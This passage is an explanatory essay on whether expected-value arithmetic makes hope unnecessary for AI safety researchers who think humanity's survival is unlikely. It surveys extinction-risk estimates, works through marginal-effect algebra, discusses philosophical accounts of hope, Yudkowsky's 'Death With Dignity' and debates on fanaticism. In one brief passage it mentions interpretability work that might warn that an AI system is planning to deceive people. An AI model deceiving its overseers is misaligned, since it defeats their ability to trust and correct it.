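# Whether expected-value reasoning makes hope redundant for AI safety work

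## The question and the ideas it depends on

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from causing catastrophic harm, in the worst case the extinction of humanity. Some people who work on it think the effort will probably fail. Why should a researcher who puts humanity's chance of surviving advanced AI at 3 per cent keep working on safety when she could leave for a more pleasant job?

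One argument for AI safety work appeals to expected value. If an AI safety researcher's work raises the chance of human survival by even a minute amount, that amount multiplied by the value of everything survival would save is greater than the expected value of anything else she could do. Some people who accept this argument add that it makes hope redundant. Others reply that arithmetic does not motivate people, or that hope commits a person to a course of action in a way that no calculation can.

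Her 3 per cent is a credence, the probability that a person assigns to a claim. Two researchers can read the same papers and form different credences, and credences about humanity's survival differ enormously.

### Who thinks survival unlikely

Few AI researchers are as gloomy as she is. In December 2024 the research group AI Impacts asked researchers how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results, gives a median answer of 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023, and a mean of 18.3 per cent. About a quarter of the researchers put the risk at 25 per cent or more. Only a tenth of those invited replied, and AI Impacts suspects that the survey under-represents staff at the leading AI companies. Individual answers also vary widely. According to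 *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers who answered one such question gave figures from 0 to 100 per cent.

Estimates are lower when the question is narrower. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel of experts estimated in May and June 2026 the chance that, by 2100, AI will kill more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2 per cent if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and 10 per cent if AI can by then match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

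Individual estimates vary much more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists second-hand figures: below 0.01 per cent for the AI scientist Yann LeCun, 46 per cent for the safety researcher Paul Christiano, over 95 per cent for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and 99.9 per cent for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. More recent statements fall in between. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares the odds to a coin toss in an interview described in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Nate Soares of MIRI thinks it more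 likely than not that humanity has less than a decade left, and told an interviewer that he had paid nothing into his retirement account for ten years, according to Business Today's *‘AI could end humanity in...’*.

A small group, including Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy, puts the chance of survival at a few per cent. But the question of motive applies more widely. A researcher who puts it at 90 per cent can still think her own work is very unlikely to decide the outcome, and she too may wonder what motivates her to continue.

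A simple model in *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, helps explain how informed people reach such different estimates. Humanity survives if any one of four safeguards holds: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful; humanity bans the research; powerful systems have goals that let humanity live; or people reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. The chance of destruction is the chance that all four fail, found by multiplying together the chance that each fails given that the earlier ones have failed. Someone who gives every safeguard a 90 per cent chance of working gets 0.1⁴, or one in ten thousand. At 50 per cent each the result is 6.25 per cent, and at 10 per cent each it is about 66 per cent. To reach the 97 per cent of the researcher in the example, someone who rates the safeguards equally must give each less than a 1 per cent chance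 of working.

Some of the spread also comes from differences in definition. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, near-extinction and a loss of human autonomy as failure to survive, whereas the catastrophe in the Forecasting Research Institute's question could leave most people alive. And nobody can check the extreme forecasts. Forecasters usually define the event precisely, set a deadline and wait, but Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, calls this "not wholly satisfactory" when the event is everybody's death. He quotes the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who thinks 10 per cent is a reasonable figure but also thinks that nobody knows how to arrive at a sensible one.

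### What the calculation contains

The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a man can get to the airport by train or pay £15 more for a taxi. He thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the train will run so late that he misses his flight and has to buy a new ticket for £400. The expected value of the train is 0.05 × (−£400) + 0.95 × £0 = −£20. The expected value of the taxi, if it is sure to arrive in time, is −£15. So he should take the taxi, even though the train would probably get him there in time.

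The researcher's calculation works the same way. Her work will most likely make no difference, but it is still worth doing if success would be valuable enough to make up for its low probability. The calculation depends on her marginal effect, which is how much her own work changes the probability of survival. Her credence of 3 per cent is a separate quantity, so a person can be very pessimistic about survival and still think that her work shifts the odds a little.

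### What hope is, and why it looks redundant

Hope differs from optimism, though in everyday speech people often use the words interchangeably. Optimism is the belief that a good outcome is likely, so the researcher, who puts the chance at 3 per cent, is not optimistic. Hope requires much less. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017), a patient can hope for a miraculous cure without expecting one.

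Philosophers call their two-part definition of hope the standard account. As Milona states it in *Finding Hope*, a person hopes for an outcome if and only if she desires it and believes that its probability is between 0 and 1. The second condition excludes outcomes she believes are impossible, such as riding a magical dragon across the galaxy, and outcomes she believes are certain, such as the sun rising tomorrow. It sets no minimum above 0, so she can hope for an outcome that she thinks has a 3 per cent chance.

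On this definition, anyone who accepts the argument from expected value and wants humanity to survive already hopes, whether or not she would use the word. The argument guarantees the belief that hope requires, because if a researcher's work raises the probability of survival at all, survival must be possible with her work and uncertain without it. The calculation also seems to include the desire, since it assigns survival a value, and her desire for survival looks like that same value as she feels it. Hope would then add nothing to the calculation. The weak point is the step from value to desire, because a person can judge that survival is valuable without feeling any motivation to work for it.

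Defenders of hope also face a dilemma, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in general terms. Philosophers disagree over whether hope contributes anything to action beyond what the underlying desire contributes. If it does, its defenders must explain what it adds, and the standard account contains nothing that could explain this. If hope adds nothing to a person's practical reasoning but still moves her, it does so without giving her a reason. One may then suspect that hope distorts her conduct, making a researcher work harder than her own assessment of the case supports, or work on something that her assessment doesn't favor.

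The argument so far depends on the standard account, which Milona reports that contemporary philosophers of hope unanimously reject. One objection is that two people can want something equally and give it the same probability, yet differ in hope. Milona discusses an example by the philosopher Ariel Meirav, in which a man comes home elated with a lottery ticket. His wife wants the money as much as he does and agrees that the chance is one in a hundred thousand, but she is merely amused. *Hope*, Rioux's survey of the debate, discusses a similar case by Adrienne Martin. Alan and Bess both have terminal cancer and have joined the trial of a drug that they know has less than a 1 per cent chance of curing them. They want the cure equally. Alan dwells on how slim the chance is, while Bess's hope of being in the lucky 1 per cent keeps her going.

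Bess has what philosophers call substantial hope, which also organises a person's attention, feeling and action around the outcome. One proposed explanation, from Philip Pettit, is that she acts as if a cure were likely.

Two AI safety researchers could share the same credence of 3 per cent, the same wish for survival and the same estimate of what their work achieves. The same expected-value calculation would then describe them both. If one still works like Bess and the other like Alan, the calculation has left out part of what motivates them.

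Some philosophers doubt that such cases show this much. Rioux wonders whether Alan and Bess want the cure equally, since they attend to and imagine different things, and on an influential view attention and imagination are part of desiring something. Milona keeps the two ingredients of the standard account, a desire for the outcome and a belief that it is possible, but adds that the belief must directly shape the desire. A despairing person has both, but the belief does not directly influence the desire. If Milona is right, an expected-value calculation contains both ingredients of hope but may still fall short of it, because a person can enter a value and a probability without her belief shaping her desire.

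### Redundant for what?

A motive can serve at least three purposes: it can show that the work is worth doing, help a person choose among her options, and sustain her once she has chosen. Hope might be unnecessary for one of these purposes and indispensable for another, and "redundant" means something different for each.

Hope is redundant as a justification if the conclusion that the work is worth doing still follows when every mention of hope is removed from the argument. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the risk of extinction at 10 per cent or more, and SMARTmania reports him as saying that he would leave the company if he did not believe that his work directly reduced the risk. His reason is the marginal effect of his work, and it involves no hope beyond the thin kind in the standard account.

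A person's choice depends on how she ranks her options. The researcher might build tools for detecting dangerous AI systems, or she might join a campaign to ban them. Cappelen and colleagues argue that such a decision should depend on how likely each route to survival is and how far human action can change that likelihood. An expected-value calculation includes both. If hope doesn't change her ranking, it is redundant to the choice. If it moves a project to the top because the story of its success is more stirring, it is worse than redundant, unless its defenders can show that the new ranking is better.

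Whether hope is redundant for sustaining effort is an empirical question. A researcher may accept a sound argument for her work and still stop doing it a few months later. Hope is redundant for sustaining effort only if people without it persist as long, and work as well, as people who have it. The suspicion that hope distorts judgment is also weaker here, since a feeling that keeps someone doing what she already has good reason to do need not distort her judgment.

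People disagree about what hope contributes to AI safety work, if anything. One view, for which Yudkowsky's "Death With Dignity" post is a starting point, is that expected value supplies all the motivation the work requires. Some critics doubt that an expected-value calculation favours the work when survival is very unlikely. Others accept the calculation but argue that people with limited willpower need hope to act on it. Another claim is that hope, unlike expected value alone, supports commitments that a person does not reconsider every time the evidence changes. Some also hold that a person can work without hope or calculation, out of dignity, duty, loyalty or acceptance, much as Albert Camus asked readers to imagine Sisyphus happy in his hopeless labour.

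## The case that expected value is enough

Some people think an expected-value calculation gives the researcher with a 3 per cent credence all the motivation she needs. Their argument has four steps.

1. When she chooses between AI safety and another job, what matters is her marginal effect, however high or low the probability of survival is.
2. If the stake is large enough, even a very small marginal effect is worth more than the work costs her.
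3. If she cares about the stake, she therefore has a sufficient reason to do the work.
4. Hope changes neither her marginal effect nor the size of the stake, so it adds nothing to that reason.

Simple algebra shows why the level of the odds drops out. Let p be the probability of survival if she doesn't do the work, Δ the amount her work adds to it, V the value of survival, and c the value of what she gives up by turning down the pleasanter job. Count the value of catastrophe as zero. If she works on AI safety, the expected value is (p + Δ)V − c. If she takes the other job, it is pV. Subtracting one from the other gives

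ΔV − c

and p has disappeared. She should do the work if ΔV is greater than c, whether she puts humanity's chances at 3 per cent or at 90.

Even a small effect can outweigh what she gives up, counting only the 8 billion or so people now alive. If her career raises the chance of human survival by one in a million, the expected gain is 8 billion divided by a million, or 8,000 lives. If she has overestimated her effect a hundredfold, the gain is still 80 lives, which is a lot compared with the benefits of a more pleasant job. People who also count future generations get far larger figures, though some critics distrust any calculation that multiplies so small a probability by so large a stake.

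The same rule comes up in arguments about charity. In *refusing to quantify is refusing to think about trade offs*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant argues that donors should ask how to do the most expected good that morality permits, rather than how to be sure of doing some good. A researcher who wanted certainty might retrain as a nurse, while one who wanted the most expected good might stay in AI safety. Another participant objects that this is a big moral commitment. A contractualist, who judges acts by principles that nobody could reasonably reject, may mean something quite different by "doing good". So caring about human survival doesn't quite give the researcher sufficient reason to stay in AI safety. She must also accept that a small chance of a vast benefit can be worth more than a certain small one.

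If the researcher does accept it, she may not need anything else to get her to act. People often act on small probabilities without relying on hope. A driver fastens a seat belt even though the journey will almost certainly end safely without it. If asked why, the driver would mention the risk and how little effort the belt takes, and nobody would think that part of the motive was missing. The researcher can explain her work in the same way. But the comparison makes the argument look stronger than it is, because fastening a belt takes a second and her work takes years.

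The claim that hope changes neither factor needs some qualification. Survival is worth the same to humanity whether or not she feels hopeful, but her marginal effect depends on the problem, on other people and on what she does, and she may do more if she is hopeful. Someone who thinks the calculation is enough can reply that she already had a reason to do the extra work, because it raises the probability of survival. If only hope gets her to do it, hope is useful in the way that sleep is, because it keeps her able to do what she has reason to do anyway. Hope would still be redundant as a justification, though perhaps not for sustaining effort.

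### The level of the odds and the difference she makes

People despair because humanity's chance of survival seems low. A safety researcher who pictures the most likely future sees one in which humanity dies and her work has made no difference. That future looks the same whether or not she does the work, so picturing it gives her no reason to do it. An expected-value calculation compares the chance of survival with her work and without it, say 3.0001 per cent and 3 per cent. The result depends on the difference between the two figures, however low both are.

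A colleague of hers might put the chance of survival at 90 per cent but work on a problem that other people will solve anyway. He will probably feel better about the future than she does. But if her work raises the chance of survival by one in a million and his doesn't raise it at all, she has more reason to work than he does.

A reader made a similar point in a comment on *Fighting without hope*, a 2023 post by Akash about people who keep working after losing hope. The reader warned against rounding small effects down to zero, which can easily lead to burnout. The reader thought that someone whose work really has no effect on the probability of success is probably right to leave, but that a small effect is different. The reader also claimed that raising the probability by 0.0001 percentage points makes more of a difference when it starts at 5 per cent or 0.1 per cent than when it starts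 at 51 per cent.

The warning is sound, but the comparison is mistaken if "difference" means expected value, because the chance goes up by one in a million in each case.

| Chance before | Chance after | Probability added | Expected lives saved, of 8 billion | Increase relative to the starting chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51.0001% | 1 in a million | 8,000 | 0.0002% |
| 5% | 5.0001% | 1 in a million | 8,000 | 0.002% |
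| 0.1% | 0.1001% | 1 in a million | 8,000 | 0.1% |

A given increase in the chance of success is proportionally larger when the odds are low, but it doesn't save more lives. Somebody who went by proportions would prefer doubling a one-in-a-million chance to raising a 50 per cent chance to 60, although the second improvement adds 100,000 times as much probability. The argument that pessimists shouldn't give up only requires a given increase to be worth as much at 5 per cent as at 51, not more.

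Whatever makes the odds of survival low may also make a pessimist's marginal effect small. Suppose she thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that catastrophe will come whatever anyone does, and a 10 per cent chance that the outcome is still open. If it is open, her work adds one in 100,000 to the chance of survival. Her marginal effect, Δ, is then a tenth of that, or one in a million. If she lowers the chance that the outcome is open to 1 per cent, Δ falls to one in ten million. The algebra still holds, since p does not appear in ΔV − c. But she can't assume that Δ stays the same as she grows more pessimistic. She has to ask whether her reasons for thinking survival unlikely also make her own work less effective.

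### Ranking the options and leaving the odds alone

Another commenter on Akash's post proposed acting on such estimates by roughly judging how likely each option is to succeed, multiplying that by how much good it would do, and choosing the option with the highest result. The exact numbers matter very little after that. Once a task has begun, the commenter almost never thinks about its probability of success, and reconsiders it only after major news, such as confirmation that the work can't succeed.

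The rule makes sense because a choice depends only on how the options rank. Suppose the researcher thinks three projects would add three, two and one in a million to the chance of survival. If all three estimates are ten times too high, she still picks the right project. The ranking is less secure when one of her options is to leave AI safety for another job, because she could misjudge the value of all three projects by the same factor without misjudging the value of that job.

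Checking the odds every week also takes time, will probably upset her, and seldom changes what she should do. Suppose a company releases a powerful new AI model and her credence in survival falls from 5 per cent to 3 per cent. If her three projects stay in the same order and the best is still worth doing, she should carry on. But if the release convinces her that she has two years left rather than ten, a project that needs eight years drops to the bottom of the list. News matters to her decision only if it changes which option is best, and a large fall in her credence may not do that.

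She can follow the rule without hope. But the commenter also advised people to anchor emotionally on doing the right thing, which suggests that ranking options does little to motivate a person until they feel something about choosing the best one.

Hope may even seem worse than redundant. A post on LessWrong, the web forum where much of this debate has taken place, asks why anybody hopes at all. The post is about hope in general, not AI, and starts from the observation that people sometimes avoid hoping for something wonderful and quite possible because they can't bear the disappointment. Hoping must therefore have a drawback that merely wanting an outcome and thinking it possible does not.

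The writer compared hopes with goals. Both pick out a particular outcome and make a person especially happy if it happens and especially unhappy if it doesn't. But while trying harder at a goal makes success more likely, hoping harder makes failure hurt more without improving the odds. Why not simply prefer better outcomes to worse ones, without staking one's happiness on any of them? The writer had no firm answer, but suggested that hopes may be a side effect of having goals, or may show other people what a person would aim for if she had the power.

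On this account, hope adds to c without adding to Δ, so the researcher would do better without it. The argument fits outcomes that a person can only watch, such as somebody else's football match. It fits the researcher's case less well because she can influence the outcome, and her hope may affect how hard she tries. The writer assumed that hoping and trying are separate, which people who think hope sustains effort deny.

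### "Death With Dignity"

*MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*, which Yudkowsky published on LessWrong on 1 April 2022, is the best-known attempt to give pessimists a measure of success, and it shows the same tension between arithmetic and feeling. Yudkowsky wrote that humanity would not solve the alignment problem, which is how to make powerful AI pursue goals that are safe for people, and would not even try very hard. Since he thought survival was out of reach, he argued that people should help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

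One of his examples was Chris Olah, who studies what happens inside AI models. Yudkowsky expected that Olah's research would at best let someone at an AI company warn, speculatively, that its system might be planning to deceive people, and that the managers would go ahead anyway. He still thought it more dignified for humanity to die after such a warning than without anyone having tried to produce one.

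Because the post appeared on April Fool's Day, it was unclear how much of it Yudkowsky meant. In the Q&A that ends the post, an imaginary reader asks whether it is all an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky replies that of course it is, then adds that it may preview what he will need to say if matters get that desperate. Jeffrey Ladish, who responded within days in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), thought most of it was serious because he had heard Yudkowsky say nearly all of it on other days of the year. Many readers took it seriously too. In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, Ruby Bloom (2025) lists the post, the announcement of Google's language model PaLM, and the release of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 as events that month that made many people much more pessimistic.

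Yudkowsky measured dignity in humanity's log odds of survival, which are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. Each doubling of the odds counts as one bit. A project that raises the chance of survival from one in a million to two in a million roughly doubles the odds, so it earns about one bit of dignity.

Progress is easier to see in log odds when survival is very unlikely. If you plot the probability of survival against the log odds, you get an S-shaped curve that is steepest at 50 per cent and nearly flat at both ends. Yudkowsky thought humanity was far down the flat part on the left, where a project can make real progress while the probability hardly moves.

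If survival has a one-in-a-million chance and twenty projects each double the odds (a gain of one bit), the chance after the first project is two in a million. It is about one in a thousand after ten, 34 per cent after nineteen, and 51 per cent after twenty. Most of the rise comes at the end, but the early projects matter just as much, because if any one of the twenty were missing, the chance would stop at about 34 per cent. The value of one person's bit therefore depends on how many bits other people supply. Yudkowsky predicted that a handful of projects would earn only a few bits, that more bad news would follow, and that everybody would then die.

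His unit and expected value rank projects in the same order for someone choosing between them at a given moment, because the project that adds more bits also adds more probability. The two measures disagree when the starting points differ. A rise from 5 per cent to 5.0001 per cent is worth about five times as many bits as a rise from 51 per cent to 51.0001 per cent. The reader who ranked the first gain higher was therefore right about dignity, but the two gains have the same expected value.

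Bits are also a poor guide to how much of one's life to give to the work, because a small improvement in the log odds raises the probability of survival more than eight times as much at 50 per cent as at 3 per cent. Yudkowsky seems to have set his own effort by how much it could raise that probability. He wrote that he had fought hardest when survival looked close to an even chance, to the point of partly burning himself out, and that he was now trying a little less hard and taking some time off.

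The post therefore supports using expected value to measure work and compare projects. But Yudkowsky did not think the measure would motivate people by itself. He admitted that at such odds "it may be hard to feel motivated about continuing to fight", since doubling humanity's chances only takes them from 0 per cent to 0 per cent after rounding. On the figures used above, going from one in a million to two in a million is worth 8,000 lives in expectation, the same as going from 51 per cent to 51.0001 per cent. Yudkowsky knew this and still thought people needed to reframe the goal emotionally.

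In "Death with Dignity", Eliezer Yudkowsky advised readers not to invest all their emotion in survival, a reward they probably wouldn't get, and to aim instead for dignity, which they could have even if humanity died. He measured humanity's dignity by its log odds of survival, but he also promised that anyone who earned humanity a single point would die with a hundred points of their own. That bonus has no basis in the log odds. It gives people something to feel proud of when their effect on the probability of survival is too small to feel.

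One commenter on Ladish's reply thought the idea of dignity could help people choose between plans, as well as keep going. When two plans both seem to have a 0 per cent chance of preventing extinction, people can't easily tell which is likelier to work, but they may be able to tell which is more dignified. If one plan earns three units of dignity and another earns four, they can pick the second. This would only help if their sense of what is dignified matched the log odds of survival, and the ordinary meaning of "dying with dignity" makes that harder. When Ladish searched for the phrase, the first results were about terminally ill people choosing to end their lives, which suggests accepting death rather than working to prevent it. Ladish agreed with Yudkowsky about the strategy but found the name depressing, and he called hope "a useful motivator".

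Yudkowsky also warned against a misuse of expected value that can look like hope. Someone with a clever scheme might reason that everybody is dead anyway if it fails, so he may as well act as if it will work. Yudkowsky said that people who reason like this rarely stop at one convenient assumption. They meet another unwelcome fact, assume that away too, and soon live in an imaginary world. If they make ten such assumptions, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all ten hold is less than one in a thousand.

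He expected that if humanity survived, it would be because people had kept an accurate view of their situation and were ready to use luck that nobody had predicted. An expected-value calculation is only as good as its probabilities, and a researcher who cheers herself up by raising them may pick the wrong project. That is a good reason to distrust hope if it works by changing what she believes, but the standard account doesn't require hope to change beliefs.

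### Pursuing value in 2025

Bloom's guide, published three years after Yudkowsky's post, makes the argument more plainly. Bloom thinks doom very likely and guesses at a 3 or 5 per cent chance that things still go well. But Bloom describes living in the face of doom as "just a special case of living", in which a person tries to gain as much value as possible, as at any other time. Bloom still places most of the expected value in the future ("Small 'e' perhaps, but still enormously large 'v'") because the future could be so large.

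Bloom asks whether someone who had lost $999,000 of a million dollars in a fire would burn the remaining $1,000. They obviously wouldn't, which shows that a great loss is no reason to throw away what is left. But the person already has the $1,000, so the example doesn't settle whether a tiny chance of an enormous benefit is worth years of work.

Bloom separates "harvesting" (enjoying value now) from "sowing" (preparing for value later). Someone who looked only at the size of the future might spend every hour sowing. Bloom gives three reasons to harvest as well: people work better if they have some fun and see their families, the future may never arrive, and a person who enjoys nothing now may lose sight of what she is trying to save. Like Yudkowsky, Bloom thinks sacrificing the present makes less sense at the bottom of the S-curve than in the middle.

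Bloom's reasoning involves very little hope. Bloom refuses to take comfort from the thought that "there's a chance", because it might distort a person's beliefs and spoil their plans. But Bloom doesn't rely on the calculation alone. Much of the guide is about making room for painful emotions. Bloom also asks how a good person would live at such a time, and concludes that a good person keeps trying. On this view, consequences determine what counts as virtuous, but Bloom finds it more natural to think in terms of virtues than calculations. Expected value justifies the work, and wanting to be a good person helps Bloom keep doing it.

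A footnote in the guide suggests why expected-value calculations may not be enough. Bloom recalls an informal remark by Yudkowsky, without being sure where he made it, that most people can't work hard on a plan unless they feel it has at least a 70 per cent chance of success. Bloom cites no study for this. If it is true, dignity points have a practical advantage, because a researcher may be able to find a plan that is 70 per cent likely to earn one point, though she has no plan that is 70 per cent likely to save the world.

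Bloom also worries that some people who say 3 per cent feel in their gut that the chance is much higher. If so, it would be hard to test the view that a calculation is enough by asking those who hold it, because a researcher might sincerely report that the calculation keeps her working when she is also motivated by optimism she hasn't noticed.

### How many people hold the pure view?

Very few of these writers rely on expected value alone. Five applied it to AI safety work: Yudkowsky, Ladish, Bloom and the two commenters on Akash's post. Only the commenter who ranks the options and stops checking the odds comes close to relying on it alone, and that commenter still wants an emotional anchor.

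The other four hold mixed views. Yudkowsky adds dignity to the calculation, Ladish adds hope, and Bloom adds virtue and the acceptance of painful feelings. The commenter who compared the percentages added that most soldiers fight for their squadmates and for what their families and friends expect of them. The same commenter said that useful work in good company is more motivating than most of the work humans have ever done. Neel Nanda's reason for staying at Google DeepMind is compatible with the pure view, but it doesn't commit him to calling hope redundant.

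Other writing on the subject has a similar emphasis. *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*, a collection of resources updated in 2023, has a section of posts on facing despair about AI, which its introduction describes as mostly about emotional stances and philosophies rather than actions. But such writing is a poor sample of the people who do the work, because those for whom the calculation is enough have little reason to write about how they cope.

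## Whether the calculation still favours the work when survival is very unlikely

The chance of survival does not appear in the formula ΔV − c, so a researcher can be very pessimistic and still have reason to work on AI safety. But her marginal effect, Δ, may shrink as survival becomes less likely, and so may the value of survival, V. Some philosophers also doubt that she should multiply the two when Δ is very small.

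### What a bit is worth at different odds

If effort adds to the log odds of survival, as Yudkowsky assumed when he measured dignity in bits, a project worth one bit doubles the odds, whatever they were before. It raises a survival chance of p to 2p/(1 + p), a gain of p(1 − p)/(1 + p).

| Chance before | Chance after one more bit | Gain in percentage points | Gain as a share of the gain at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
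| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 | 28% |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 | 100% |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 | 49% |
| 3% | 5.8% | 2.8 | 17% |
| 1% | 1.98% | 0.98 | 6% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 | 0.6% |

The same project adds about 17 times as much to the probability of survival when that probability starts at 50 per cent as when it starts at 1 per cent. One researcher contributes only a small fraction of a bit, and for very small contributions the ratio rises to about 25.

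Effort may not work like this, though. In the model by Cappelen and colleagues, humanity survives if any one of four safeguards holds, so work on one safeguard matters only if the other three fail. If an optimist is right that each of the others has a 90 per cent chance of holding, making the fourth one percentage point more reliable adds only 0.001 of a percentage point to the chance of survival. If a pessimist is right that each has a 10 per cent chance, the same improvement adds 0.73 of a point.

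The opposite happens if survival requires four things all to go right. If each has an independent 32 per cent chance, humanity has about a 1 per cent chance of survival. Making one of them a percentage point more likely raises the chance of survival by only about 0.03 of a percentage point, because at least one of the other three will probably go wrong anyway. So whether pessimism reduces a researcher's marginal effect depends on why she is pessimistic.

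### When another use of the effort is better

This calculation assumes that the log-odds picture is right and that a researcher's career adds one hundred-thousandth of a bit to the log-odds of survival. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, her work saves about 14,000 lives in expectation if the chance of survival starts at 50 per cent, 1,600 at 3 per cent, 550 at 1 per cent, 55 at 0.1 per cent and a twentieth of a life at one in a million.

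She could instead take a better-paid job and give $40,000 a year for ten years to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that in 2019 the foundation prevented the death of one young child for every $3,710 donated. At that price, her $400,000 would prevent about 108 deaths. AI safety work has a much higher expected value than the donations at 1 per cent and a lower one at 0.1 per cent, and the two are equal at about 0.2 per cent.

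But this comparison assumes the children are safe from AI. If a catastrophe kills everyone at the end of the decade, a child saved halfway through gains five years of life instead of sixty or more, and the donations buy about 540 years in all. At a 0.1 per cent chance of survival, her AI safety work saves 55 people in expectation, who might each gain forty years, or 2,200 in total. Donations would save more years of life than the safety work only if the chance of survival fell below about 0.02 per cent.

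A pessimistic researcher who wants to do something else should therefore look for benefits that arrive soon. Relieving someone's pain this year is worth the same whether or not humanity survives the decade. The same is true of the researcher's own enjoyment of an easier job.

### Tiny probabilities

Multiplying very small probabilities by very large values can give absurd results. Speyer's *Pascal Cuts Both Ways* describes a puzzle called Pascal's mugging, in which a mugger demands five dollars and says, without evidence, that something incredibly bad will happen if his victim refuses. He is almost certainly lying, but however little credence she gives his story, he can threaten something bad enough to give paying the higher expected value. If she thinks there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that he is telling the truth, and he threatens to kill a quadrillion people, then paying him saves 1,000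 lives in expectation.

Philosophers call the willingness to accept bets of this kind fanaticism. Wilkinson defines it as the view that, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, some value V is large enough that a chance ε of V is better than v for certain. Anyone who maximises expected value without a limit on value is a fanatic in this sense, because εV is greater than v whenever V is greater than v/ε. The post *introduction to expected value fanaticism* describes a potion that almost certainly kills whoever drinks it, but has a one-in-a-billion chance of giving her, her family and her friends a trillion years of happy life. Her own expected gain is 1,000 happy years, so a fanatic should drink it.

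The philosopher Bradley Monton, whom Wilkinson names among the opponents of fanaticism, proposes ignoring outcomes whose probability is low enough. It is hard to specify exactly which outcomes to ignore. In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Petra Kosonen, who has written on the same problem, discusses a version called tail discounting, which leaves out the very best and very worst outcomes. Tail discounting avoids some difficulties, but a person who follows it can end up paying for something she could have kept for free.

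Wilkinson agrees that fanaticism is counterintuitive but thinks the alternatives are worse. One of his arguments begins with a trade that seems reasonable, giving up a certain benefit for a 99 per cent chance of a vastly greater one. It seems just as reasonable to then accept a slightly lower chance of something vastly greater again. After 2,000 such steps, the chance is about two in a billion. Anyone who prefers the original benefit to this final gamble must refuse one of the steps, although each looks like a good trade.

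Another argument is that blocking fanaticism can make a choice depend on events it cannot affect. If fanaticism is blocked by putting a ceiling on value, so that each extra happy life adds less than the one before, the value of a gamble depends on how many happy people have already lived, including in ancient Egypt. A researcher choosing a career might then need archaeological evidence. Wilkinson defends this argument against newer objections in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

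He also thinks people's intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In studies he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in 1,000,000. Many respondents thought an operation with a 1 per cent risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. People who treat 1 per cent as zero could easily misjudge work that raises humanity's chances from 3 per cent to slightly more than 3 per cent.

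*AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* argues that AI safety researchers do not need to win the argument over fanaticism. When the essay's author asked people in the field how likely humanity was to go extinct within a decade, they gave figures such as 10, 20, 50 and even 99 per cent. Nobody gave a figure like one in a sextillion and then appealed to the size of the stakes. The author's rough guess was 1 per cent, about the chance that a person has red hair. According to a summary of Kosonen's paper on tiny probabilities and the far future, she also rejects the argument that existential risks are so improbable that people should ignore them.

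These figures are for the chance of catastrophe, whereas Δ is the chance that one person prevents it. A reader who works in AI safety commented under the essay that even if the risk is large, a typical person's influence on it may be vanishingly small. Speyer raises a related worry about pessimists. If survival is improbable enough, appealing to how good the future could be is itself a Pascalian argument, with a utopia in place of the mugger's threat.

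Readers of "Death With Dignity" argued about this too. One was puzzled to see people associated with MIRI defend tiny chances of a huge payoff, and quoted Yudkowsky's own words: "I abjure, refute, and disclaim all forms of Pascalian reasoning". In the earlier LessWrong post on existential risk where he said this, Yudkowsky also wrote that people who organise their lives around a one-in-10,000 chance of an enormous reward will almost certainly fail.

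Yudkowsky added that he meant this to apply to whole projects, not to each person's share in them. When a large effort must either succeed or fail, one more dollar or hour can add only a little to the probability of success, and he did not consider that Pascalian. He objected to giving the entire route to survival a tiny probability and then using the size of the payoff to shut down discussion of whether to put the effort elsewhere.

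Small contributions add up, which is a good reason to judge the project as a whole. If 10,000 researchers each add one in a million to the chance of survival, together they add a full percentage point. If each of them leaves because her own contribution is so small, that percentage point is lost. Drivers who fasten their seat belts act on a probability far smaller than one in a million. Speyer puts the chance of a serious crash on a short car journey at about one in a hundred million.

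Under Yudkowsky's earlier rule, a researcher is reasoning like the victim of Pascal's mugging if they put the chance of survival at one in a million, but not if they put it at 3 per cent. Another commenter on "Death With Dignity" drew the line in a similar place. They thought hard work would obviously not be worth doing if it only raised an unimaginably small chance of survival fivefold, but that 1 in 100 was far too high a chance for humanity to give up on.

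### Danger in later centuries

Many people who think that the risk of extinction is high also think that reducing it has astronomical value. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that the first belief undermines the second, because high risk lowers V, the value of survival. Surviving one danger is worth less if another is likely to kill everybody soon afterwards.

His simplest model comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. Every century of human life has the same value, v, every century carries the same risk of extinction, r, and nothing of value follows extinction. The expected value of the future is then

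v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

The future is worth four centuries of human life if the risk is 20 per cent per century, and 999 centuries if it is 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose that somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r. This raises humanity's chance of getting through the century by fr. Getting through is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for the later ones, which comes to v/r. The value of the cut is therefore

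fr × v/r = fv

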